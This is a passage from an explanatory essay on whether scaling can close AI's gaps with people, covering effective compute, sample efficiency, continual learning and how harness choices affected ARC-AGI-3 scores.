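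Lourie and colleagues also cite earlier work in which as few as 39% of tasks improved predictably with scale. On other tasks, performance jumped suddenly, got worse, or got worse and then better. Predicting loss is therefore easier than predicting skill. But they also cite evidence that models pre-trained on the same data to the same loss have about the same abilities, even if their architectures differ. If so, developers who want a model with different strengths at the same loss should probably change the pre-training data.

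### Algorithms that pay off at scale

So far the horizontal axis has been physical compute. Using effective compute instead adds another difficulty, because it requires knowing how much physical compute each better algorithm saves.

Researchers usually assume that an algorithm multiplies compute by a fixed factor. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by trying to account for the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They took a small modern transformer and removed its innovations one at a time. Most of the innovations had less than doubled its efficiency. All of them together, including the switch from LSTMs to transformers, made training only 7.9 times as efficient. Adding published estimates for innovations they couldn't test still left the total gain below 100-fold.

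They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, up to about 29 million parameters, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The trend gives a factor of 352 when extended to the compute budgets of 2023. The switch from LSTMs to transformers and the better division of compute between model and data that came with Chinchilla together account for 88% of the total gain they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

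When two architectures improve at different rates as compute grows, no single number describes how much better one is than the other. Suppose the reducible part of the loss falls as C^(−0.075) with an old architecture and as C^(−0.1) with a new one. To match an old model trained with compute C, the new architecture needs compute proportional to C^0.75, so its advantage is proportional to C^0.25. Each time C grows a millionfold, that advantage grows about 32-fold.

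This makes effective compute depend on the choice of reference. If a developer keeps using the new method and gives it 10,000 times more compute without improving the algorithm, effective compute grows by four OOMs measured against the new method but by 5.3 measured against the old one. The extra 1.3 OOMs look like algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues describe a real case, a series of ever larger transformers that use mixture of experts, which activates only part of the network for each token. The series seems to gain about 63% in algorithmic efficiency every year compared with LSTMs, but only has a constant twofold advantage over ordinary transformers.

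A forecast that some weakness will survive six more OOMs of effective compute is therefore incomplete until the forecaster names the algorithm against which those OOMs are measured. The problem is smaller over short periods. Gundlach and colleagues found that removing four of the refinements made since 2017 from a modern transformer barely changed the slope of its scaling curve, so a fixed multiplier describes those changes well. Forethought's essay treats all algorithmic progress as a fixed multiplier. This doesn't fit the switch to transformers, and many sceptics think AI needs another change that large.

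One would ordinarily model capability as A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme alternative, min(A, T) × T, in which better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them. If A is 100 and T is 10, capability is 100. Doubling A changes nothing, while doubling T raises capability to 400. If this model were right, a shortage of compute would also stop most algorithmic progress, and the argument that better algorithms could close the remaining gaps without more hardware would fail.

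The paper also offers the less worrying explanation that researchers developed algorithms suited to large scales because compute was growing. If it stopped growing, they might look for algorithms that work well at a fixed scale, which nobody has had much reason to do.

The figure of 352 is uncertain because it extrapolates from very small models across several orders of magnitude. The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning how to train transformers. The experiments leave out better data and reinforcement learning, and the curves from Zhang and colleagues suggest that these omissions matter. If algorithmic progress were one multiplier, it would shift every benchmark's curve to the left by the same amount, but in their data the curve for mathematics moved much further than the others. Effective compute would therefore have grown faster when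 measured on mathematics than when measured on knowledge.

Scale-dependent algorithms are also a problem for sceptics because, as Gundlach and colleagues point out, a new method might do worse than existing ones at small scale and better at large scale. For instance, a disappointing prototype of a world model wouldn't be strong evidence that world models can't close the gap LeCun describes.

### A test that could settle it

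To test whether AI will always be worse than people at running a small shop, researchers would first have to fix a human baseline. This could be the median result of fifty experienced shopkeepers who use the same simulated shop and tools as the AI and have enough time to learn the simulation. If researchers switched the comparison to the best shopkeeper once AI matched the median, AI could reach the original baseline and still be counted as worse than people.

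Researchers would also need models of several sizes, trained by one method and spread over at least three or four orders of magnitude of compute, so that only compute varied. Leaderboards can't provide this, since their larger models are usually newer and differ in many other ways. The models should all use the same harness and the same amount of reasoning.

Developers should not have trained any of the models for the test, because otherwise the curve would show how much effort they put into shopkeeping. This is probably the hardest condition to meet. Epoch AI suggests looking for an unusual benchmark that hasn't leaked into training data, but outsiders can't be sure what counts as unusual because they don't know what the models were trained on. Researchers can look for signs of the problem afterwards. Zhang and colleagues compared scores on the 2025 edition of AIME, a school mathematics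 contest, with scores on an older set of problems. They found no clear sign that models released after the contest did better on it than their general level predicted, but they couldn't rule out a modest effect.

Finally, scores would have to be well above the floor and well below the maximum. Models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP would barely help distinguish curves A and B above, while models between 10^26 and 10^28 FLOP would separate them quite clearly. If a tenth of the official answers are wrong, even a perfect model will seem to reach a ceiling at about 90%.

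A curve that flattened below the shopkeepers' score under these conditions would be strong evidence for the scale-only claim. To support the step-by-step claim, researchers would have to repeat the test as training methods improved and find that the curve kept flattening below that score. One such test at the leading developers' scale would be very expensive, and repeating it would take years.

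## Learning from little data

People seem to be far more sample-efficient than AI, meaning that they need much less data or practice to reach a given level of skill. A curve of scores against compute doesn't show how much data a model needed to reach each score, so it doesn't measure sample efficiency. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), Dwarkesh Patel argued that bigger versions of today's models can't match people's sample efficiency.

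Patel thinks models have improved mainly because developers gave them more and better data, and he isn't sure the models have become much better at learning from it. He describes reinforcement learning as a way of making data, since the model's successful attempts become examples for it to learn from. This works only if the model sometimes succeeds, so developers first pay experts to demonstrate the task. According to Patel, every skill takes at least hundreds of experts, even a modest one like turning old documents into polished Word files.

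### How large the gap is

Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Over 18 years, with 16 waking hours a day, that comes to 210 million words, which he rounds to 200 million. He puts the training data of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and calls the difference close to a millionfold. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times the human figure and 100 trillion is 500,000 times, so a millionfold gap requires 200 trillion. (He treats a word and a token as the same thing, which makes little difference at this scale.)

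The human figure is plausible. *AI Learning Efficiency*, an essay on Wellesley College's computer science website, supposes that a child hears 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day, which comes to only 105 million words by age four. The essay calls that rate absurdly high, and Patel's rate is a third of that. His figure for models is harder to check, since leading developers rarely publish the size of their training sets.

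A bigger problem is that a developer may have used far more text than the model needed. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, write that some developers now train on 2,000 tokens per parameter, a hundred times the Chinchilla ratio. A frontier model also learns tax law, organic chemistry and dozens of languages from its text, which is more than any 18-year-old knows. Frank (2023), in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, compares a skill that both have, reasoning about new tasks. Language models seem to become able to do this from a prompt only after training on enormous amounts of text. Children do it from an early age, and by middle childhood they quickly master new games and devices.

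Patel's other main comparison, which LeCun also uses, is with a teenager who learns to drive in about 20 hours. Patel says Waymo and Tesla have needed at least a thousand to ten thousand times more data than she has, even counting all 16 years of her earlier experience. Sixteen years contain about 93,000 waking hours. Waymo's 200 million real miles, at an average of 25 miles an hour, amount to 8 million hours, less than a hundred times as many. Patel's figure is right for Waymo only if the billions of simulated miles count too. Waymo also drove many of its real miles after the system worked, and it couldn't have opened a taxi service with the crash rate of a new teenage driver. The gap is probably real, but these figures don't measure it well.

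### Evolution and the senses

One objection is that evolution already trained the brain, so a lifetime's data is only the last part of what a person learned from. Patel answers that the genome is too small to hold a trained network. He gives its size as 3 gigabytes, but it is closer to 0.75 gigabytes, because it has about 3 billion letters and each is one of four, which takes two bits. A frontier model, which he guesses has 5 trillion parameters, takes up 10,000 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

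This shows that people aren't born with anything like a trained model's weights. But a short genome could still let a learner get by with much less data by specifying how the brain learns and what it finds rewarding. Patel accepts this, and suggests that evolution found good settings and training objectives and that people learn the rest in childhood. If he is right, the objection explains the gap, but AI researchers would still have to find equally good settings and objectives to close it.

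He adds that evolution can't explain why models need so much data for each new skill after pre-training. An educated adult doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. This is his better reply, but it has the same weakness as his token count. Developers keep buying examples as long as they improve the product, and nobody has shown that a model needs all of them.

Another objection is that people also learn from what they see, hear and touch. Patel estimates that counting this input would raise the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. The gap would then shrink to between 100 and 10,000 times for a model trained on 10 to 100 trillion tokens, although a fair count would also include the model's images and audio.

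Patel replies that people who are blind or deaf from birth miss much of this data but are just as intelligent. Gwern, in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, makes the same point and adds that most sensory data is redundant. Someone who looks at a computer screen for an hour receives a huge number of bits, nearly all of them predictable from the moment before. He also notes that adding images to training data hasn't much changed how quickly models improve with scale.

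These replies make it unlikely that the volume of sensory data explains human intelligence. They don't show that people could do without the senses altogether, since a blind child still learns about objects by handling them. Patel also claims that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far less language than 200 million words, but he gives no figure, and a deaf child in a signing family may see a great deal of language.

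### The infinite-parameter calculation

The third objection is the most relevant to scaling. Larger models need less data to reach the same loss, and the brain has about 100 trillion synapses. If a synapse is roughly equal to a parameter, perhaps models would learn as efficiently as people once they were twenty times bigger. Patel replies that, according to the Chinchilla law, even infinitely many parameters would reduce the data needed by a factor of only about ten.

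The calculation starts from the best way to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and data. At that point

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

With α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the size term A/N^α is 0.28/0.34 ≈ 0.82 times the data term B/D^β. An infinite model has no size term. The data term can therefore grow to 1.82 times its old value before the loss is back where it was. Since the data term is proportional to 1/D^0.28, the data can shrink by a factor of

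$$\left(1 + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta} = 1.82^{3.57} \approx 8.5$$

Patel's "about ten" is right for a model that divides its compute optimally between size and data. Chinchilla's size term is only about half its data term, so its saving would be a factor of a little over four.

But many current models are much smaller than the formula recommends. A model with a tenth of the optimal parameters and ten times the optimal data takes the same compute to train and sees 2,000 tokens per parameter, as in the practice Kim and colleagues describe. If the data term is 1 at the optimal point, it is 0.52 for this model, and the size term rises from 0.82 to 1.80. The two terms add up to 2.33, which is 4.4 times the data term alone. An infinite model could match this loss with about 200 (4.4^3.57) times less data.

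Much of the models' apparent need for data therefore comes from a choice to keep them small. Two hundred is still far below 50,000, the low end of Patel's range for text, but it falls within the range of 100 to 10,000 that results from counting sensory data. So the argument depends more on the reply about the senses than he suggests.

He says that different constants wouldn't change the nature of the result. This is true for values near the published ones, but if both exponents were 0.1, the same formula would give a saving of a factor of about 1,000. Nobody knows whether a law fitted to models with at most about 16 billion parameters also holds for a model with 100 trillion parameters trained on very little text, let alone an infinitely large one.

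Patel's comparison is also mismatched, because the formula gives the data a model needs to reach the same loss, and people don't reach that loss. Gwern observes that even GPT-2 seems to predict the next token better than people do, though it is far worse at almost everything else. A person who has read and heard 200 million words is therefore worse than a frontier model at the task the formula measures and better at other things, rather than a very efficient version of the same model. The calculation is good evidence that enlarging models won't save much data if developers keep training them the same way, but it can't show how far that leaves them from human learning.

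### Experiments with scarce data

Developers have had little reason to use data efficiently because text has been plentiful, but text is becoming scarce relative to compute. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that text on the web grows by about 3% a year, while the compute used for pre-training grows fourfold each year. The AI100 panel warned of the same shortage.

The simplest remedy is to show the model the same text again. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites earlier work in which repeating text up to four times was almost as good as using fresh text, but the gains from further repetition fell off quickly. With too many repetitions, the model memorises the text and overfits.

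Kim and colleagues looked for better ways to learn from little data by training models on only 200 million tokens with no limit on compute. The usual approach of repeating the data more and adding parameters lowered the loss to 3.75, after which it rose. They then increased weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero during training and so makes memorising harder. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. With weight decay set this way, bigger models always did better, and extrapolating the trend gave an estimated loss of 3.43 for an infinitely large model.

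They also trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling. Each model picks up different patterns, so the average predicts better than any single model. Combining everything gave a projected loss of 3.17 for infinitely many models of infinite size, and the usual recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match that. The best ensemble they trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, did as well as the usual recipe would with 3.75 times as much text. Users wouldn't necessarily have to run all the models, because a single small model distilled from an eight-model ensemble kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

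In these experiments, the loss term for model size N fell as 1/N^1.02, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues found 1/N^0.34 for Chinchilla. Better training changed the shape of the curve, so we can't assume the Chinchilla constants apply to a method designed to save data.

The largest data saving Kim and colleagues report is 17.5-fold, for extra mathematical training of an existing 3-billion-parameter model. Eight models trained on 4 billion tokens and averaged together scored 40.6% across three mathematics tests, while one model trained in the standard way on 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%. But the standard method was badly tuned. On 4 billion tokens, just updating the model after smaller batches of text raised its score from 30.6% to 34.5%. Better tuning would probably also have raised the score on the full 73 billion tokens, which would make the saving smaller.

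In the BabyLM challenge, researchers train language models on at most about 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by the age of twelve. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) claims a tenfold saving in data when training on 100 million tokens, using an ensemble of models with 18 billion parameters in total. This is Q Labs' own figure, which it reached within a few weeks of starting.

Another approach is to have a model rewrite the existing training text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, used an outside model to paraphrase each web document up to 32 times, which reduced the data needed by a factor of 1.48. Splitting each document into pieces and inserting an explanation of how each piece leads to the next reduced it by a factor of 1.80. They found that these gains add to those from ensembling. However, the outside model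 had itself learned from vastly more text than the 200 million tokens in the experiment, so some of the saving may come from that earlier training. The researchers argue that a model could eventually rewrite its own training data, but training one from scratch to test this would have cost them too much.

All these experiments used very small models. Kim and colleagues (2025) tested their recipes on up to 1.6 billion tokens, found that the curves had nearly the same shape, and concluded that the savings should persist with more data. But in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) trained models with up to 600 million parameters on repeated and paraphrased text and found that extra compute replaces less and less data as models and datasets grow. They didn't study ensembles or heavy weight decay, so the two results don't contradict each other.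 Still, a frontier dataset of 10 trillion tokens is more than 6,000 times larger than any that Kim and colleagues tested, and a fivefold or tenfold saving could easily shrink at that scale.

Suppose it doesn't, and that we could multiply Q Labs' tenfold saving by the 200 from the calculation above. This is generous, since both rely partly on extra parameters. The combined saving would be 2,000-fold, which would leave a gap of 25 times for a model trained on 10 trillion tokens and 250 times for one trained on 100 trillion. Ordinary research has clearly begun to reduce the need for data, which counts against the step-by-step claim, but it would have to reduce it much further to close the gap.

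### Gwern's proposal

Gwern thinks a different way of training could close most of the gap at once. He starts from grokking, an effect researchers found in small networks learning simple arithmetic. The network first memorises its training examples and gets nearly every new problem wrong. If training continues long after that, the network sometimes begins to solve new problems, because it has replaced its memorised answers with a general method.

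He suspects that language models stop at something like the memorising stage. They quickly learn a mixture of remembered facts and shortcuts that predicts most text well, and ordinary training does little to move them off it. A network would have to move a long way from that solution, and perform worse for a time, to reach a general method.

To do this, Gwern would train an enormous network, with at least 10 trillion and perhaps more than 100 trillion parameters, because a network with far more parameters than it needs should have more routes from one solution to another. He would train it on only about 100 million words of text, as varied as possible so that memorising it helps little. The learning rate, which sets how much each update changes the network, would rise and fall in cycles. High rates would knock the network out of its current solution, and low rates would let it settle into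 a better one. He compares this to childhood, when people make odd mistakes, forget most of what happens to them and develop in spurts.

One pass over 100 million words (about 130 million tokens) with 100 trillion parameters takes 6ND ≈ 8 × 10^22 FLOP, so the compute used for GPT-4 would be enough for about 250 passes. Speed limits a run like this more than total compute does, because the run needs many small updates one after another, and a bigger cluster of chips can't speed those up much. Developers would also have to find the right settings by trial and error.

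Gwern calls the proposal speculative, and there is almost no direct evidence for it. He cites Kim and colleagues and NanoGPT Slowrun because they also combine many parameters, heavy regularisation (measures against memorising, such as weight decay) and repeated passes over the data. But Kim and colleagues found that their models improved smoothly as they grew, with no late leap to a general method, so their success doesn't support the distinctive part of Gwern's theory. The result hardly refutes the theory either, because his smallest network would be thousands of times larger than their biggest.

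The blogger Sean Goedecke finds the idea plausible because humans generalise better than language models, and it would be odd if networks could generalise no better than they do now. This shows that better generalisation is possible, but gives no particular reason to expect it from this recipe. The proposal is also hard to refute with a single large run, because Gwern predicts that the network will look like a failure until late in training, so any failed run might have been too short.

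Gwern suggests a test that needs less compute. Researchers would set aside the hardest 0.1% of arithmetic problems, train small models by the new method and the usual one, and compare how fast each improves on those problems with scale. The new method could be promising even if it were worse on average, as long as it improved faster. Researchers could then look inside the network to see whether it had learned real arithmetic. Gwern's example of the weakness, GPT-4, is somewhat dated, but the test could use any task on which current models are still unreliable.

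If the method worked, the change might be impossible to express as a gain in effective compute, even though its ingredients are all familiar to researchers. Because they are familiar, a sceptic who had claimed that gradual improvement of present methods would never produce human-like learning would find it hard to deny that this was gradual improvement.

### When one training run serves billions of uses

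Patel himself doubts that AI needs to learn from as little data as humans do to automate common office work. A person who had to read all the public code on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer would never be worth training. An AI can read it all, and what it learns can then be used in billions of sessions.

Suppose a developer spends $50 million on examples and training for one skill. The cost is five cents per use if customers use the skill a billion times, but $50,000 per use if they use it a thousand times, in which case hiring a person is cheaper. Inefficient learning therefore matters least for tasks that many people do in much the same way, such as preparing standard accounts. It matters more for unusual tasks, and Patel thinks many jobs consist largely of those. He counts software engineering among these jobs and would bet that demand for human software engineers will be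 higher in 2028 than in 2026, partly because AI makes them more productive.

According to Patel, the AI companies plan to get around this by first automating AI research, then having the automated researchers solve the sample efficiency problem. He leaves open whether AI that learns so inefficiently could do that. The problem is at least convenient to practise on, because NanoGPT Slowrun has a small fixed dataset and a clear score, as RLVR requires. An AI could run thousands of such experiments. It would be much harder to tell which results hold for a model ten thousand times larger, since each check would take a lot of compute.

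For some work, enough examples don't exist. If doctors have recorded only 300 cases of a disease, no developer can buy a million more, and invented cases would contain only what people already know about the disease. A human specialist has the same 300 cases and a general medical education. A model has a broader version of that education, so the comparison depends on how much it can learn from the 300 cases when given them.

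## Learning after training and in unfamiliar situations

A model would normally get those 300 cases in its input. It could use them for the patient in question, but its weights would stay the same, and its next conversation would start without them. A junior doctor who read the same files would still remember some of them a year later. Today's models mostly lack the doctor's capacity for continual learning, which means gaining lasting knowledge and skill from experience without losing earlier skills.

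### Frozen weights and forgetting

Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that a released model's weights don't change when a user tells it that it did a good job. This is partly a safeguard, since some users would otherwise teach the model to be racist. But even if developers wanted to update the weights, they would struggle to do so safely because of catastrophic forgetting. A network stores everything it has learned in the same weights, so training it on something new can overwrite older knowledge. Researchers first saw this in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and it still happens in large language models.

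The reason is visible in the training procedure. Each step of gradient descent moves the weights a small distance η in the direction that most reduces the error on the new material, L_new. The error on the old material, L_old, then changes by approximately

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\, \nabla L_{\text{old}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{new}}$$

The two gradients measure how each error changes with the weights. Learning the new material also reduces the old error if the gradients point in similar directions, but raises it if they point in opposing directions, because their dot product is then negative. For example, if a firm trains a model on its own unusual accounting rules, every step makes the model more likely to use those rules. Nothing in the procedure preserves the ordinary rules, because the new data contains no examples of them.

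People forget too, but more gradually. According to Transformer, the brain's hippocampus stores new memories quickly in largely separate groups of cells, while the neocortex changes slowly. Language models have no equivalent of the hippocampus. Some evidence also suggests that larger models forget more than smaller ones. If that is right, enlarging today's models would make forgetting worse, so scale alone wouldn't give them continual learning.

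### What developers use instead

The simplest substitute is a long input. A model can learn from examples or instructions in its context window, which is the text it can take in at once. This in-context learning has been known since GPT-3. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could hold about 2 million tokens, or roughly 25 novels. Patel's figure for a person is 2,000 words an hour, and he counts each word as one token. At that rate, a person would take in 2 million tokens in 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work. So the window could hold what a person takes in during a project, but not over a career, and its contents are lost when the session ends.

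Models also use a long input less reliably than a short one. In the GraphWalks test, a model has to follow links through a large network described in its input. On inputs of 256,000 to 1 million tokens, Google reported scores of 84.2% for its Gemini 4 Argon, 71.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 66.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, according to ASCII's Japanese news report *Gemini、ついに覚醒か グーグル「Gemini 4 Argon」AstraやOpus 5.5超えるベンチマークも*. Hindustan Times' *Google takes aim in frontier AI race as Gemini 4 Argon leads* gives 99.7%, 98.7% and 90.6% for the same models without stating the input length. If those scores come from shorter inputs, as seems likely, each model scored 15 to 27 percentage points lower on the longest ones.

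Written notes last longer. The model, or the software around it, saves text in a database and retrieves the relevant parts later, which is how chatbots "remember" their users. Any number of models can read the same notes, a big advantage over human memory. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) describes an experiment by the software company Agno in which GPT-5.6 wrote manuals for 25 puzzle games. Using the manuals, Gemini 3.7 Flash, a model from Google's lighter line, then scored 96.42 out of 100 on those games. But the manuals covered the same games Gemini played, so the experiment tested whether a model can use good notes, not whether it can cope with something the notes don't cover.

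A model that writes down a guessed rule may treat it as an established fact when it reads the note later. Karten's *Continual Harness* tries to prevent this by having the model grade each note from 1 (an untested guess) to 5 (repeatedly confirmed). Some knowledge is also hard to write down. An experienced salesperson can often tell that a customer is about to walk away, but a page of instructions wouldn't teach a newcomer to do the same.

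Periodic retraining puts new knowledge into the weights themselves. Developers mix old material with the new, so that the gradient also reflects the old skills and the model forgets less. This is slow and expensive, and it suits knowledge that every customer needs. A cheaper method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. If W is a table of d × d weights, the adapted model uses

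$$W' = W + BA$$

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and d columns, and r is small. With d = 8,000 and r = 8, training adjusts 128,000 numbers instead of 64 million. Each firm can have an addition of its own, and Google sells this service for its Gemini models. Transformer reports that the method works for small updates but can't handle larger changes in skill.

Some methods go further and update a model's weights while it is in use. Test-time training briefly trains a model on a puzzle's few worked examples before it answers. This was the breakthrough technique of the 2024 ARC Prize competition, where a system using it scored 53.5% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. A team from Nvidia won the 2025 competition with 24% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, using the same technique, synthetic practice puzzles and a model with only 4 billion parameters. The program usually discards the weight changes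 after each puzzle, so the model doesn't carry what it learned to the next one.

Google's Titans design, first published in December 2024, keeps the changes for longer. It attaches a small memory network to a large frozen one, and the small network updates its weights whenever it receives surprising input. Google followed this in November 2025 with Nested Learning, a design inspired by the brain. Transformer notes that experimental systems for continual learning have been far smaller than commercial ones. Still, these systems give some reason to think gradual improvements could close the gap, since developers can add changeable weights to existing models without starting again.

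### What Patel, Amodei and Douglas predicted

In June 2025 Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem". He thought it was a major bottleneck to general intelligence and that nobody would solve it within the next few years. Sutskever agreed with him in their interview that November, but Amodei had said in August that Anthropic had some evidence that the problem was less difficult than it seemed. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning "gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026.

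As far as is publicly known, by early December 2026 no leading developer had released a general model whose weights keep improving through months of use. In September, Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* still listed learning after training among the abilities that current models lack. If Douglas meant that models would learn as people do, his prediction has almost certainly failed. If he meant that notes, summaries and long inputs would become good enough for most purposes, he has a better case, but he would need to define "good enough". One could measure how much an AI assistant has learned on the job by comparing its work after six months at a firm with that of a new copy that has only read the firm's handbook.

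Patel has been right so far about how hard the problem is, but a hard problem isn't necessarily a bottleneck. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, argued that developers only need to keep scaling to get something indistinguishable from human learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made the more modest claim that models without continual learning could still transform the world. Mowshowitz could be right even if Lambert is wrong, because a model that never learns a firm's habits can still do a lot of work that doesn't depend on them.

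### ARC-AGI-3

The best public evidence on learning in an unfamiliar situation comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026 and describes in its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal, so the player has to work them out by trying things, then plan a way to win. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to make every game different from the others and from existing video games.

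Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it on their first encounter. There are 25 public games, 55 "semi-private" ones for testing commercial models and another 55 for a competition.

The score measures how many actions a player needs compared with people. For each level it is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

Here a is the number of actions the AI took and h is the human baseline. To get h, the foundation ranks the people who completed the level by how few actions they used and takes the count of the person at or just above the middle. Because the ratio is squared, an AI that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%. An unfinished level gets zero. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the first contributes a fifteenth of the score and the last contributes a third.

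The foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human median number of actions on a level. A finished level is therefore usually worth at least about 4%, so very low totals come mostly from levels the model never finished. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%. A model would get that score if it matched people on the first level of about one game in thirteen and finished no other levels.

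ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 1.5% for a later Claude model. By then the foundation had changed its instructions to invite models to carry notes from one move to the next. It didn't retest the six earlier models, so the March scores aren't strictly comparable with later ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 30.16% for that model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Each of these scores comes from a single run with the foundation's standard harness on the semi-private games.

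An AI that scores below 100% may still do better than most people, because the baseline leaves out everyone who failed to finish a level. OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. Whether Astra's 62.7% is better than an average person's score depends on how hard the public games are compared with the semi-private ones, and the foundation has given conflicting accounts. Its paper describes the public games as easier than the others, but ARC Prize's current testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private ones.

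### Why Astra also scored 99.9%

The foundation also tested Astra in a second harness, where it scored 99.9%. The difference has to do with what the model can remember from one move to the next.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the standard harness worked in July. Before each move, the model reasoned privately and then replied with an action and perhaps a short note. The harness kept the reply and deleted the reasoning. Once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters, it also dropped the oldest moves. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work the game out again at every move from its notes and the remaining history. OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and received a summary of older material. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

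The foundation answered that it uses standard settings to compare models fairly, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports. In September, however, it added a "Provider Adapter" harness that allows both features, and it now publishes the two results separately. It ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
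|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

One interpretation is that memory was missing and software supplied it. This fits well with the odd result at the bottom of the table, where Astra did twice as well in the standard harness with no private reasoning as with a little. Perhaps without private reasoning it did its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness kept. With the adapter, reasoning effort hardly mattered. When reasoning was off, there was little private reasoning to preserve, so most of the adapter's gain over the standard harness probably came from a better record of the game.

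This reading also makes the comparison with people fairer, because the human testers could remember their thinking from one move to the next. On 96% of levels, Astra at maximum effort and with its memory intact used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level, and on average it used about half as many. The foundation had expected AI to need far more exploration than people even when it won.

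On the other reading, the test measures the harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra with no reasoning in the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the standard harness by 34 points. If the choice of software matters more than how much the model reasons, it's hard to treat either score as a property of the model. The foundation also maintains that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, which lets the model keep any notes it writes. A capable person who knew their memory was about to fail would write very good notes. Astra did invent a compact shorthand for objects, rules and plans, but it still lost more than a third of the available score.

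Results with other harnesses strengthen this objection. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against past moves and use it to plan. Claude Opus 4.8, which had scored 1.5% in the official test, reached about 99% on the public games. The stronger Fable 5 helped on games where Opus 4.8 did badly, but neither model's weights changed. The result is self-reported, though, and harness designers who can study the public games can build in strategies that suit those games. In the foundation's early tests, a harness built by researchers who had seen three of the games raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game they hadn't seen and left it at 0% on another.

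That complaint doesn't apply to the adapter, because its two features are not specific to puzzle games. OpenAI uses them in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product. I therefore find the memory reading more convincing on whether AI systems can learn an unfamiliar game as efficiently as people do. The standard harness is still better for comparing different developers' models.

But learning a game is a small part of what an employee does. Most of the games take a person a few minutes, and the designers aimed for no more than about twenty. Each has fixed rules and a definite way to win. Nothing in one game was supposed to help with the next, so Astra didn't need to retain what it had learned. The foundation itself says that the games don't represent the complexity of the real world and that it isn't claiming Astra is AGI.

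Astra also still cost more per game than the human testers. Its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each. The foundation paid testers about $13 for each game they attempted and $5 more if they finished.

### How much of the gain came from scale

OpenAI's two models allow a rough division between the model and the harness:

| Model | Standard harness | With reasoning kept and history summarised |
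|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% (semi-private), 13.3% (public) | 38.3% (public) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% (semi-private) | 99.9% (semi-private) |

Changing the harness added 25 points for Sol and 37 for Astra, which had no room to gain more. Replacing Sol with Astra in the standard harness added 55. TNW notes that the news reports comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% mixed the two changes. The model seems to have mattered more than the harness's memory settings, although the comparison is inexact because the sets of games differed.

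It is not known how much of the model's improvement came from effective compute. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment without separating their effects. If effective compute grew about tenfold a year, the ordinary trend would have added less than half an order of magnitude between March and September. A rise in score from 0.50% to 62.7% is very large for that increase in compute. Astra may have had much more compute than the trend implies, or scores may jump once a model understands a game's rules. The second explanation fits the foundation's observation that once a leading model grasps how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

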